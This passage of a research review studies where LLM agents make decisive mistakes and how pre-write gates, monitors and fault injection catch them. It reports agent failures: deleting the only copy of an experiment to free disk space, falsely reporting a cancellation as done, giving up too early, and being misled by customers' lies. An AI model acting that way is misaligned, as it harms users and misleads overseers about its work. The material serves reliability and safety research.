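For example, the Airline policy allows a customer to cancel if she booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, she is in business class or her insurance covers the reason. The program calculates how many hours have passed since the booking. One of the questions is whether the customer explicitly confirmed the cancellation. The rule requires both that confirmation and at least one of the four conditions.

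When the agent proposes a write, JevAct first runs the program. A separate model called Kev then reads the conversation and gives a probability for each answer, without writing any text. JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. If the program finds a violation or the answers break the rule, JevAct discards the proposal and tells the agent what is wrong. The agent can revise its proposal twice. The next proposal after that runs without a check, so JevAct makes bad writes less likely but can't prevent them all.

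On Telecom, JevAct also checks whether the agent is giving up too early. Before the agent transfers the customer to a human or tells the customer that nothing more can be done, Kev looks for required troubleshooting steps that nobody has tried or ruled out. JevAct can then send the agent back once to try them.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in all three attempts, for the six models tested on both domains.

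| Agent | Airline, without and with JevAct | Telecom, without and with JevAct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 and 46.0 | 11.4 and 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 and 76.0 | 39.5 and 80.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0 and 44.0 | 28.1 and 34.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0 and 50.0 | 28.9 and 51.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 and 76.0 | 57.9 and 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0 and 66.0 | 53.5 and 68.4 |

The average gain on Airline is 3 points, and each task accounts for 2, so most of the differences there could be due to chance. On Telecom, all eight models tested improved, by 16.9 points on average. Even Claude Opus 5.5, which scored highest without the gate, rose from 74.6% to 82.5%.

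The check for giving up early may explain the whole difference between the two domains, but no experiment ran the Telecom write gate without it. The published ablation covers only Airline, where the write gate ran alone, and it separates the effect of the program from that of the questions. GPT-4.1 was the agent and attempted each task once.

| Gate | Success | Flags per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | None |
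| Program and questions | 72.0% | 0.38 |
| Program only | 68.0% | 0.28 |
| Questions only | 57.1% | 0.29 |
| Every write flagged once, with no check | 50.0% | 1.00 |

The program alone produced most of the gain. Making GPT-4.1 reconsider every write produced none, so the content of the checks mattered for this agent. It mattered less for gpt-oss-120b. In a separate experiment, making that model reconsider every write raised its three-attempt success from 32% to 42%. Flagging writes at random raised it by the same amount, and the full gate did no better than either.

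The Telecom gain also depends on which model plays the customer. The main tests used GPT-4.1. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the gain disappeared, with a change of −1.8 points and an interval from −7.9 to +4.4. An agent can finish a repair only if the customer follows its instructions and reports the results accurately, so a different simulated customer could easily change how much persistence helps.

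### How often JevAct raises false alarms

On a labelled set of Airline writes, Kev's answers flagged 32 of the 101 wrong writes and 2 of the 159 correct ones. The other check, a program, initially flagged 11.3% of correct writes on tasks held back for testing. Claude then reviewed a sample of the flagged calls and fixed the bugs it found, which reduced the rate to 1.4%.

The check for giving up early is much less accurate. In 609 recorded attempts to hand off a Telecom customer, it identified 319 of the 533 necessary repairs that were still undone. It also required 193 of 245 repairs that the task didn't need. An unnecessary troubleshooting step usually takes some of the customer's time, which may be why there were still large gains with such an inaccurate check. On Airline, it flagged 26% of hand-offs in runs that had otherwise succeeded, and the developers left it off.

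JevAct raises few false alarms on writes, but it misses many wrong ones. Of the 101 wrong writes, 42 failed none of the questions, because the questions mainly encode the company's policy and these writes did not match what the customer wanted. The headlamp refund would probably be one of them.

### Fixed rules and silent violations

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built a gate that uses no model. They used the Airline tasks because many of the write tools there carry out any well-formed request. The cancellation tool, for instance, checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation. When the agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 78% of its failures were what the researchers call silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. The agent therefore had no error message to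 prompt it to try something else.

Their gate is a set of short functions. Each receives the proposed call and the current database, and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason so the agent can change its plan. The researchers checked every rejection against the reference solution and counted it as correct if the reference solution also avoided the write. They also removed each rule in turn from a set of five to see how the success rate changed.

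| Rule | Writes blocked | Correctly blocked | Change in success without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel only eligible reservations | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read a record before writing to it | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 points |
| Charge correctly for bags | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 points |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 points |

Together, these four rules raised GPT-4o-mini's success from 29.6% to 42.0%, with an interval for the gain of 4.0 to 21.2 points. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same result, 30.8% to 43.1%. The gain was largest in tasks where a rule blocked something, as expected if the gate caused it. Success in those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the others it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. With GPT-5.2 as the agent, the gate raised success from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the interval for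 that gain starts at only 0.4 points and nobody has repeated the test.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's gain to the cancellation rule. The rule was right every time, which supports this, but removing it reduced the gain of about 12 points by only 2. Perhaps the read-before-write rule stops some of the same cancellations when the cancellation rule is missing. The other three rules lowered success slightly in this test, including the passenger rule, which was also right every time.

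The cancellation rule helped most in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the gate and in at most 1 of 16 without it. Newer models are still easy to mislead. When *XYEval* (2026) added misleading suggestions to the Airline tasks, GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 90% to 52% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 86% to 64%. Not all such suggestions would lead to a forbidden write, but when one does, a rule that reads the booking date from the database doesn't depend on what the customer says.

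The gate did not help on Retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Success on eight Retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked calls the agent had already corrected. A company that controls its own tools can avoid duplicate checks by putting the rules inside the tools.

### Weighing false alarms against prevented mistakes

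*Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a check before an action as a trade, in which the agent accepts recoverable false alarms to prevent silent damage. Whether the trade also raises the success rate depends on three quantities. Let P be the share of flags that are correct, g the chance that a correct flag turns a failure into a success, and l the chance that a false alarm turns a success into a failure. The gate raises success if

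P × g > (1 − P) × l

The baggage rule made 2 correct blocks and 40 false ones, so it is worth using only if a correct block is at least 20 times as likely to help as a false one is to do harm. JevAct's questions raised 32 correct flags and 2 false ones, so they are worth using unless a false flag does more than 16 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

Even a perfect P doesn't guarantee a gain, because g can be close to zero. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the gate kept blocking a forbidden write and the agent kept trying similar ones, so the agent failed all five attempts. The gate still protected the database, which may matter more to a company than the benchmark score reflects, since a blocked violation and a completed one both count as failures.

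A gate has fewer violations to prevent when the agent rarely breaks the rules, but it raises the same false alarms. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, an existing gate whose code checks a call's arguments without seeing the conversation. With GPT-5.4, it raised the share of Airline tasks solved in all four attempts from 46% to 52%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did much better without a gate, it lowered the share from 72% to 58%. Sonnet solved one more of the 24 tasks that call for a refusal, but eight fewer of the 26 that require a write.

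Kang and colleagues' own gate, PolicyGuard, uses a model that reads the whole conversation. When it blocks a write, it sends the agent a message naming the missing step, such as offering insurance before a booking. It raised Sonnet's score to 78% and GPT-5.4's to 58%, and the agents did no worse on tasks that require a write. When the researchers hid the conversation from a version of the gate, the agent failed all 104 runs that required a write, because the gate could no longer check whether the customer had agreed to anything.

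Giving the agent another route after a block may also limit how much blocking lowers completion rates. SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, makes a plan and checks it against formal rules before the agent calls any tool. During the run, a monitor blocks calls that break the rules, and the agent can return to the plan for an alternative. Adding the monitor left Gemini 3 Flash's completion rate on Airline at 62% and raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 54% to 60%. Rule violations fell to zero, from 22 for Gemini and 12 for GPT, but this was guaranteed because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules that define a violation. Three existing guards without such a plan did worse on Retail, lowering Claude Opus 4.6's completion rate from 53.5% to between 35.1% and 44.7%.

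Narrow rules can avoid most of this problem. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested a requirement to verify a bank customer's identity before any write. They first built it into an agent that moves through fixed stages, but the agent could bypass the check if the software misidentified the stage. When they attached the requirement to the write tools themselves, none of the 467 writes ran without verification, and the success rate stayed about the same. The tasks require a median of eight correct writes, and an agent that has verified the customer's identity can still change the wrong account or enter the wrong amount.

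## Do commit points capture most of the decisive steps?

People who put checks or injected faults at commit points may be relying on any of three claims:

- The agent makes its decisive mistake at a write.
- The agent makes its mistake earlier, but a check at the next write can still catch it.
- The harm becomes permanent at a write.

The headlamp run fits the third claim but not the first, because the agent made its mistake seven steps before the refund. Evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another, so each claim needs its own test.

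### Coverage, precision and lift

Take a set of failed runs with N steps in total, and let W be the writes and D the decisive steps. Three numbers describe how well the writes pick out the decisive steps:

coverage = |D ∩ W| / |D|

precision = |D ∩ W| / |W|

lift = coverage / (|W| / N)

Coverage is the share of decisive steps that are writes, and precision is the share of writes that are decisive. Lift is coverage divided by the average coverage of the same number of randomly chosen steps. A lift of 1 means the write label picks out decisive steps no better than chance.

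Coverage alone can mislead because some agents write far more often than others. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), where coding agents write tests from a specification, 60% of Claude Opus's actions create or edit files. A random 60% of its steps would include about 60% of the decisive ones, so 60% coverage there would be no better than chance. In the customer-service runs that Cuadron and colleagues studied, writes were only 14–18% of the steps, so the same coverage would be a lift of more than 3 over chance.

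The four failed runs below are invented, apart from the rules behind the headlamp refund. They show how the measures behave, not how often agents fail in each way.

| Run | Steps | Writes | Decisive steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The headlamp refund | 12 | 7, 9, 11 | 4, 10, 11 |
| The customer agrees to a $45 refund, and the agent enters $54 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| The agent cancels one of two orders and reports that it cancelled both | 8 | 7 | 8 |
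| The agent opens the wrong product's page and quotes the wrong warranty | 6 | None | 5, 6 |

Writes are 5 of the 34 steps, or 15%. The results depend on which decisive steps count.

| Steps counted | Coverage | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven decisive steps | 2/7 (29%) | 2/5 (40%) | 1.9 |
| The earliest in each run | 1/4 (25%) | 1/5 (20%) | 1.7 |
| The last in each run | 2/4 (50%) | 2/5 (40%) | 3.4 |

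The earliest decisive step shows where the agent made the mistake, and the last shows where a check could still have prevented the failure. Counting the last decisive step instead of the earliest doubles the coverage for the same runs and writes. A published coverage figure therefore means little unless the researchers say which step they counted.

### Where mistakes enter

Decisive mistakes tend to come early when coding agents work through a command line. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,794 such runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run, and two people independently reviewed them. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the median decisive error came at step 7. By about step 12, half of the failed runs had reached a point the agent never recovered from. The first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16.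 The seven models tested, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are well behind current ones.

The most common cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unverified assumption. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed that it had worked. It then built a whole website in the wrong folder. Each page could have been good on its own, and the agent didn't discover the problem until step 23, when it tried to save the work to the project's history.

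Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors by cause but did not report how many were writes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did not report this either in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task. They traced 95 failed runs back to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The median position of this fault was 18% of the way through the run. People had already labelled a decisive step in 88 of the runs. The earliest fault came before that step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40 and after it in 11.

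An origin before the labelled step is consistent with the label, because a plan can contain a wrong assumption that the agent acts on only later. The 11 runs with an origin after the labelled step are harder to reconcile with the labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues report that in most of these runs the agent had repaired the labelled mistake and a different fault caused the failure.

The study has two serious limits. First, Claude did all the annotation, and the paper gives no figures for agreement with human annotators on the same protocol. Second, no action touched a shared or third-party system in 92 of the 95 runs. The agents were mostly answering questions or writing programs in a sandbox, so they had almost no chance to make a mistake when committing to an external action. The finding that faults enter early is useful, but it can't show that faults seldom enter at writes when an agent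 handles many refunds and bookings.

The human labels also have problems. In 26 of 58 hand-built runs in the larger collection, the model provider's content filter cut off the agent coordinating the others. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. The labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25.

Mistakes can also come later in a run. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people label the earliest error responsible for the failure in each of 400 failed runs on the Airline and Retail tasks of *τ²-Bench* and 86 failed coding runs. In both groups, these errors often came in the middle of the run or later, after the agent had questioned the customer or explored the code. So even among coding runs, the timing varies between sets of tasks.

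Of the customer-service errors whose type the annotators agreed on, 60.7% were reasoning errors, 14.8% planning errors, 13.5% observation errors and 6.1% action errors. These categories describe what went wrong, not which tool the agent called, so the 6.1% is not the share of decisive steps that are writes. For example, an agent that misreads the refund policy and immediately submits the refund makes a reasoning error at a write.

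### Decisive steps in 47 coding runs

The closest thing to a direct count comes from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, which found, as the opening section mentioned, that reads made up most of the decisive steps in failed coding runs. The method behind that figure avoids asking anyone which step looks wrong. The researchers rebuilt the state of the files after a given step, let the agent carry on from there 8 to 32 times, and counted how often it succeeded. This estimates

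V(h_t) = the chance of success after step t, with the steps that remain

In a failed run, the chance of success starts at the agent's usual success rate on the task and ends at zero. The drops at each step, V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t), add up to the whole loss, and the paper calls the step with the largest drop decisive. This differs from the definition used so far, because a later step can have a small drop and still be one where a correct action would have saved the run.

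Code edits had very low coverage, at 6% of the decisive steps. Their lift can't be calculated because the paper does not give the share of edits among all steps. A rougher calculation is possible for all steps other than reads, which include test runs and scripts as well as edits. These made up 25% of all steps and 19% of the decisive ones, for a lift of about 0.8. There were only 47 runs, and the lift would be about 1 if the decisive step had been something other than a read in three more of them, so the sensible conclusion is that the decisive steps looked much like any others.

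In a run on the plotting library Matplotlib, 9 of 32 continuations from step 5 succeeded, but none of 32 from step 6 did. At step 6, the agent decided that the bug must be in a different class from the one it was reading, then ran a file search. The damage came from that decision. The search itself changed nothing, so a log of tool calls would give no reason to look at the step more closely.

The researchers also marked a point of no return, after which they could be reasonably confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%. Their per-run figures show that 23 of the 47 runs had passed this point before the first edit. In those runs, a gate on that edit would have come when the agent was already very unlikely to recover by itself. The gate could still have helped by supplying the right diagnosis, since these continuations measure only what the agent does without new information.

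These results call for some caution. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over many steps, and no single drop accounted for half the loss. When the researchers tested their procedure on simulated curves with a known decisive step, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. The agents were also fairly small open models, and the writes were edits to local files, which are among the easiest to reverse.

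### When the scoring decides the answer

Cuadron and colleagues found that too many or too few writes predict failure far better than too many or too few reads. Their benchmark's scoring guarantees much of this association, so the result is weaker evidence for the opposite view than it looks. The benchmark mostly compares the final database with a reference, and an agent can change the database only by writing to it. Every failure must therefore involve a wrong, missing or extra write, except in runs that fail because the agent didn't tell the customer something.

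Extra reads have no such link to the score. An agent may look up an order twice and still finish with the right database, so the number of reads will predict failure poorly even if a single bad read can make a run fail. The result shows that agents damage the records through writes, which is true by definition, but it can't show that the mistakes start there.

Coding benchmarks have the same feature, because their tests examine the final code or files. That makes the 47 coding runs more informative. Every failure had to end in a wrong or missing edit, yet the largest drop in the chance of success rarely came at an edit.

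Annotators can introduce a similar bias when they label failures. Qi and colleagues gave theirs a list of the database conditions each run had failed to meet, along with three models' suggestions for the responsible step. This must have made the work easier, but an annotator who starts from a wrong record will naturally search backward from the write that produced it.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs and counted a step as an error only if it was a "state-changing decision", excluding passive reads. This definition favors commit points over reads. A wrong thought can count, so an agent that draws a bad conclusion while opening a file may get an error label, while one that opens the wrong file without saying why may not.

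Four AI judges used this same rubric on the 47 coding runs. They placed 31% of their labels on edits, about five times the share that resampling found. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* attributes the difference to judges noticing a wrong idea when the agent writes it into the code. The rubric's wording may also have contributed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

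Scoring by outcome also hides harm in runs that succeed. In one case that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The project built correctly, so the benchmark scored the run as solved. A search for decisive steps would skip this run because nothing had failed, but a gate on deletions would have stopped the deletion. This is the best kind of case for commit points, though it supports only the claim about permanent harm and is not evidence about task success.

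### Mistakes that the next write can reveal

An early mistake weakens the case for commit points less if evidence of the mistake is still available at the next write. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 68 of the 95 failed runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. According to the annotating model's labels, an independent reviewer reading the neglected evidence could have found the error in 74% of runs. Nobody reran the agents with such a reviewer, so that figure is at best a plausible upper estimate.

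A reviewer may not use such evidence, like the unopened order on the headlamp customer's profile, even when it is in view. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of 600 runs and judge whether each was already beyond recovery. When it flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the core requirements. For failures caused by a false assumption, adding the requirements raised the share caught from 15% to 32%. A write gate has an easier job because it judges a specific action, but it will need the user's request as well as the policy.

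A gate also has to stop the write for the right reason. In an Airline run from Qi and colleagues, a customer with a $200 budget asked to upgrade only her outbound flight. The airline's policy requires one cabin class for the whole reservation, but the agent offered the upgrade at step 25 and submitted the change at step 27. The system priced both flights in business class, and the call failed because the total exceeded the balance on her gift card. The agent concluded that the card was the problem, tried other ways to pay and eventually transferred her to a human.

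The mistake came two steps before the write, and an error about the gift card stopped the write. That error led the agent in the wrong direction for the rest of the conversation. A gate that mentioned the cabin rule would probably have let the agent explain the real choice to the customer.

### Failures with no wrong write

A write gate can't catch a failure in which the agent never attempts the write. In the third invented run, for example, the agent never submits the second cancellation. Agents often fail by doing too little. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) tested agents on tools that sometimes broke. In 26.7% of the failed runs, the agent stopped early or returned an invalid answer. In another 48.6%, it kept calling tools after the first error without recovering.

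Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway through nearly half of its runs on a set of web tasks. That model is old now, and newer ones presumably get stuck less, but a gate at commit points would still not catch this type of failure, because an agent circling among search pages may never reach a commit point.

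Research agents may have no commit points. The agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 36.7 tool calls per run, all of them searches or page visits. Their failures are wrong or incomplete answers, and the write label covers none of the steps responsible. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), human annotators working on another benchmark counted repeated searches among the steps that contributed to failure. If an agent kept sending the same fruitless query, they marked every repeat after the first as a contributing step.

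Private data can also leak through a web request that looks like a read. The write label covered only 62% of the harmful calls in Waghmare and Sufi's replayed attacks.

The easiest way to catch omissions and wrong answers is to check the end of the run as well. JevAct does something similar on Telecom, where it examines attempts to give up, and SpecAgent holds the agent's last message on one benchmark. In the invented set, adding the four closing messages raises the number of checked steps from 5 to 9. Coverage of all the decisive steps rises from 29% to 57%, and coverage of the last decisive step in each run rises from two in four to all four. The lift over all the decisive steps rises only from 1.9 to 2.2 because more steps are checked.

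This repair does not help with a write that looks valid but rests on an earlier wrong belief. For example, if two people share a first name and the agent invites the wrong one, the invitation is still well formed, and a checker that compares it with the user's request can find that the names match.

### Other ways to find the important steps

Rerunning an agent many times can show how much each step matters. For the 47 failed coding runs, resampling from the steps took an average of 331 continuations per run, about 55 of which served only to test the judges' labels. The measurements can help improve an agent. In an offline calculation, starting afresh at the measured restart point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. When the researchers restarted the agent in practice, it succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

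The drop in V measures how bad the agent's own choice was. A related measure asks how much the choice mattered. Let Q(h, a) be the chance of success if the agent takes action a after history h and then continues as usual. The gap between action values is

gap(h) = max Q(h, a) − min Q(h, a), over the actions a under consideration

In an environment that responds the same way each time, the drop at step t equals V(h_{t−1}) − Q(h_{t−1}, a_t). The drop and the gap differ when the agent acts well. If an agent sends a refund to the right card, the drop is zero, but the gap is large because the wrong card was also available. The gap is more useful for choosing where to inject a fault, because an injected fault turns a good step into a bad one. Estimating the gap also takes more compute, since each alternative action needs its own continuations. Liu and colleagues estimated values of this kind to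 train the controller in *Agents' Last Doubt*, which was practical only because the runs were simulated.

Measuring a model's uncertainty takes little extra compute if the developer can see the probabilities it assigns. The usual measure is the entropy of the next action, −Σ p(a) log p(a), which is high when the probability is spread across several actions. If the probabilities are hidden, the developer can sample the next step several times and see how often the answers agree. But many serious mistakes come from unverified assumptions, and the model may not be uncertain when it makes them. The headlamp agent, for example, had found a headlamp and had no obvious reason to be uncertain.

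Asking a model to read the run and name the first mistake costs well under a dollar per run but works poorly. Rahman and colleagues found that the best of six judges located the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. On the 47 coding runs, the chance of success did not fall at about two thirds of the steps that judges named. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first separates steps that introduce an error from steps that pass it on, then assesses whether correcting a candidate would recover the expected answer. It matched the human label in 46.0% of automatically generated multi-agent runs and 29.1% of hand-built ones.

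A small trained detector can check each action for errors before the agent takes it. In *Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built one from a graph of past runs, in which actions are linked by what the agent saw between them. The detector assigned the right error label to 62–93% of actions, depending on the agent and the task, across household simulations, text games, simple science experiments and travel planning. It needs labelled runs from the environment where it will be used.

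| Measure | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Write label | Free, if the tools have correct labels | Edits were 6% of the decisive steps in the 47 coding runs |
| First edit in the run | Free | 7% of the lost success lay within one step |
| Random step | Free | 4% |
| Model as judge | Under a dollar per run | 16% for the best judge |
| Model uncertainty | Almost free | Likely to miss confident mistakes |
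| Trained detector | Labelled runs, then a small model at each step | 62–93% of labels right on four simulated benchmarks |
| Resampling | 331 continuations per run | Exact step in 28% of simulated trials |
| Gap between action values | Continuations for every alternative action | Limited by the same sampling noise |

The first edit captures 7% of the loss, compared with 4% for a random step and 16% for the best judge. These figures are comparable because *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* computed all three in the same way. The first edit's result is respectable for a rule that needs no model, but all three methods miss most of the loss.

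### Where to inject faults in training

During training, a developer can deliberately introduce a fault, such as a broken tool reply, and reward the agent for recovering. Writes are good places to do this because software can find them without interpreting the run, and a program can check afterward whether the records are right. Some faults also occur only at writes. When the reply to a payment is lost, as in Li's sandbox, the agent can learn to avoid duplicates, which it wouldn't learn from repeating a search after a lost reply. An untrained agent would also do permanent damage at writes, so practice there is useful even if mistakes seldom begin there.

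The objection is that an agent trained only on these faults will practise the wrong skill for many failures. It will learn what to do when a payment times out, but not how to doubt a belief it formed ten steps earlier or notice that it has left half the task undone. It may even come to treat everything before a write as safe. EffectWorld gives some reason to worry, since a model that learned to ask for confirmation in an office became less likely to ask in a shop.

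Zhao and colleagues found that visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs. The agent responded to at least one such signal before it was too late in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The missing skill may therefore be responding to these signals in time, but this is only a correlation, and easier tasks may produce clearer signals. Evaluators could test this by injecting faults that leave a clue and checking whether the agent follows it up before it commits.

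A reasonable compromise is to start with a write in a successful run, trace each value in the call back to the step that supplied it, and put the fault at that step. For the headlamp refund, the order number came from step 4, so the training environment could show the January headlamp first and leave the March one in an order that the agent hasn't opened. The agent earns the reward if it looks further, or asks which headlamp broke, before it submits the return. The program still checks only the final refund, so scoring takes little compute, but the task trains the agent to read carefully before it writes.

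The same approach can use milestones, which are intermediate goals such as "found every order containing a headlamp". Wang, Gooding and colleagues rewarded a 12-billion-parameter model for reaching milestones on web tasks, and the full training method raised its success rate from 6.4% to 43.0%. They didn't inject faults, but rewarding a milestone just before a write would reward an agent for doing the lookup that the headlamp agent skipped.

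A fault has to be recoverable, wherever it is placed. If the environment hides the March order completely, the agent can learn only to give up or guess. The agent also learns little from a fault it always survives, because many training methods compare good attempts with bad ones. A developer can check for both problems by running the agent eight times from just after the fault and keeping the fault only if some attempts succeed and others fail. This takes eight continuations instead of hundreds, but it may discard many candidates. Even without injected faults, only 21 of the 150 coding tasks in the resampling study had between two and six successes in eight tries.

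Training also needs many runs without faults, or the agent may learn to reopen the order before every refund. Omissions need their own exercises. For example, trainers could report a failed cancellation to the agent as "request received" and score whether it checks the order before telling the customer that the cancellation is done.

None of these studies compares training on faults at writes with training on faults at the reads those writes depend on. A simple experiment would train two copies of a model, one on each kind of fault, with the same number of faults, and test both on lost replies, misleading records and unfinished tasks. Until someone runs it, a developer with a fixed budget would do better to divide the faults among these three problems than to put them all at writes.
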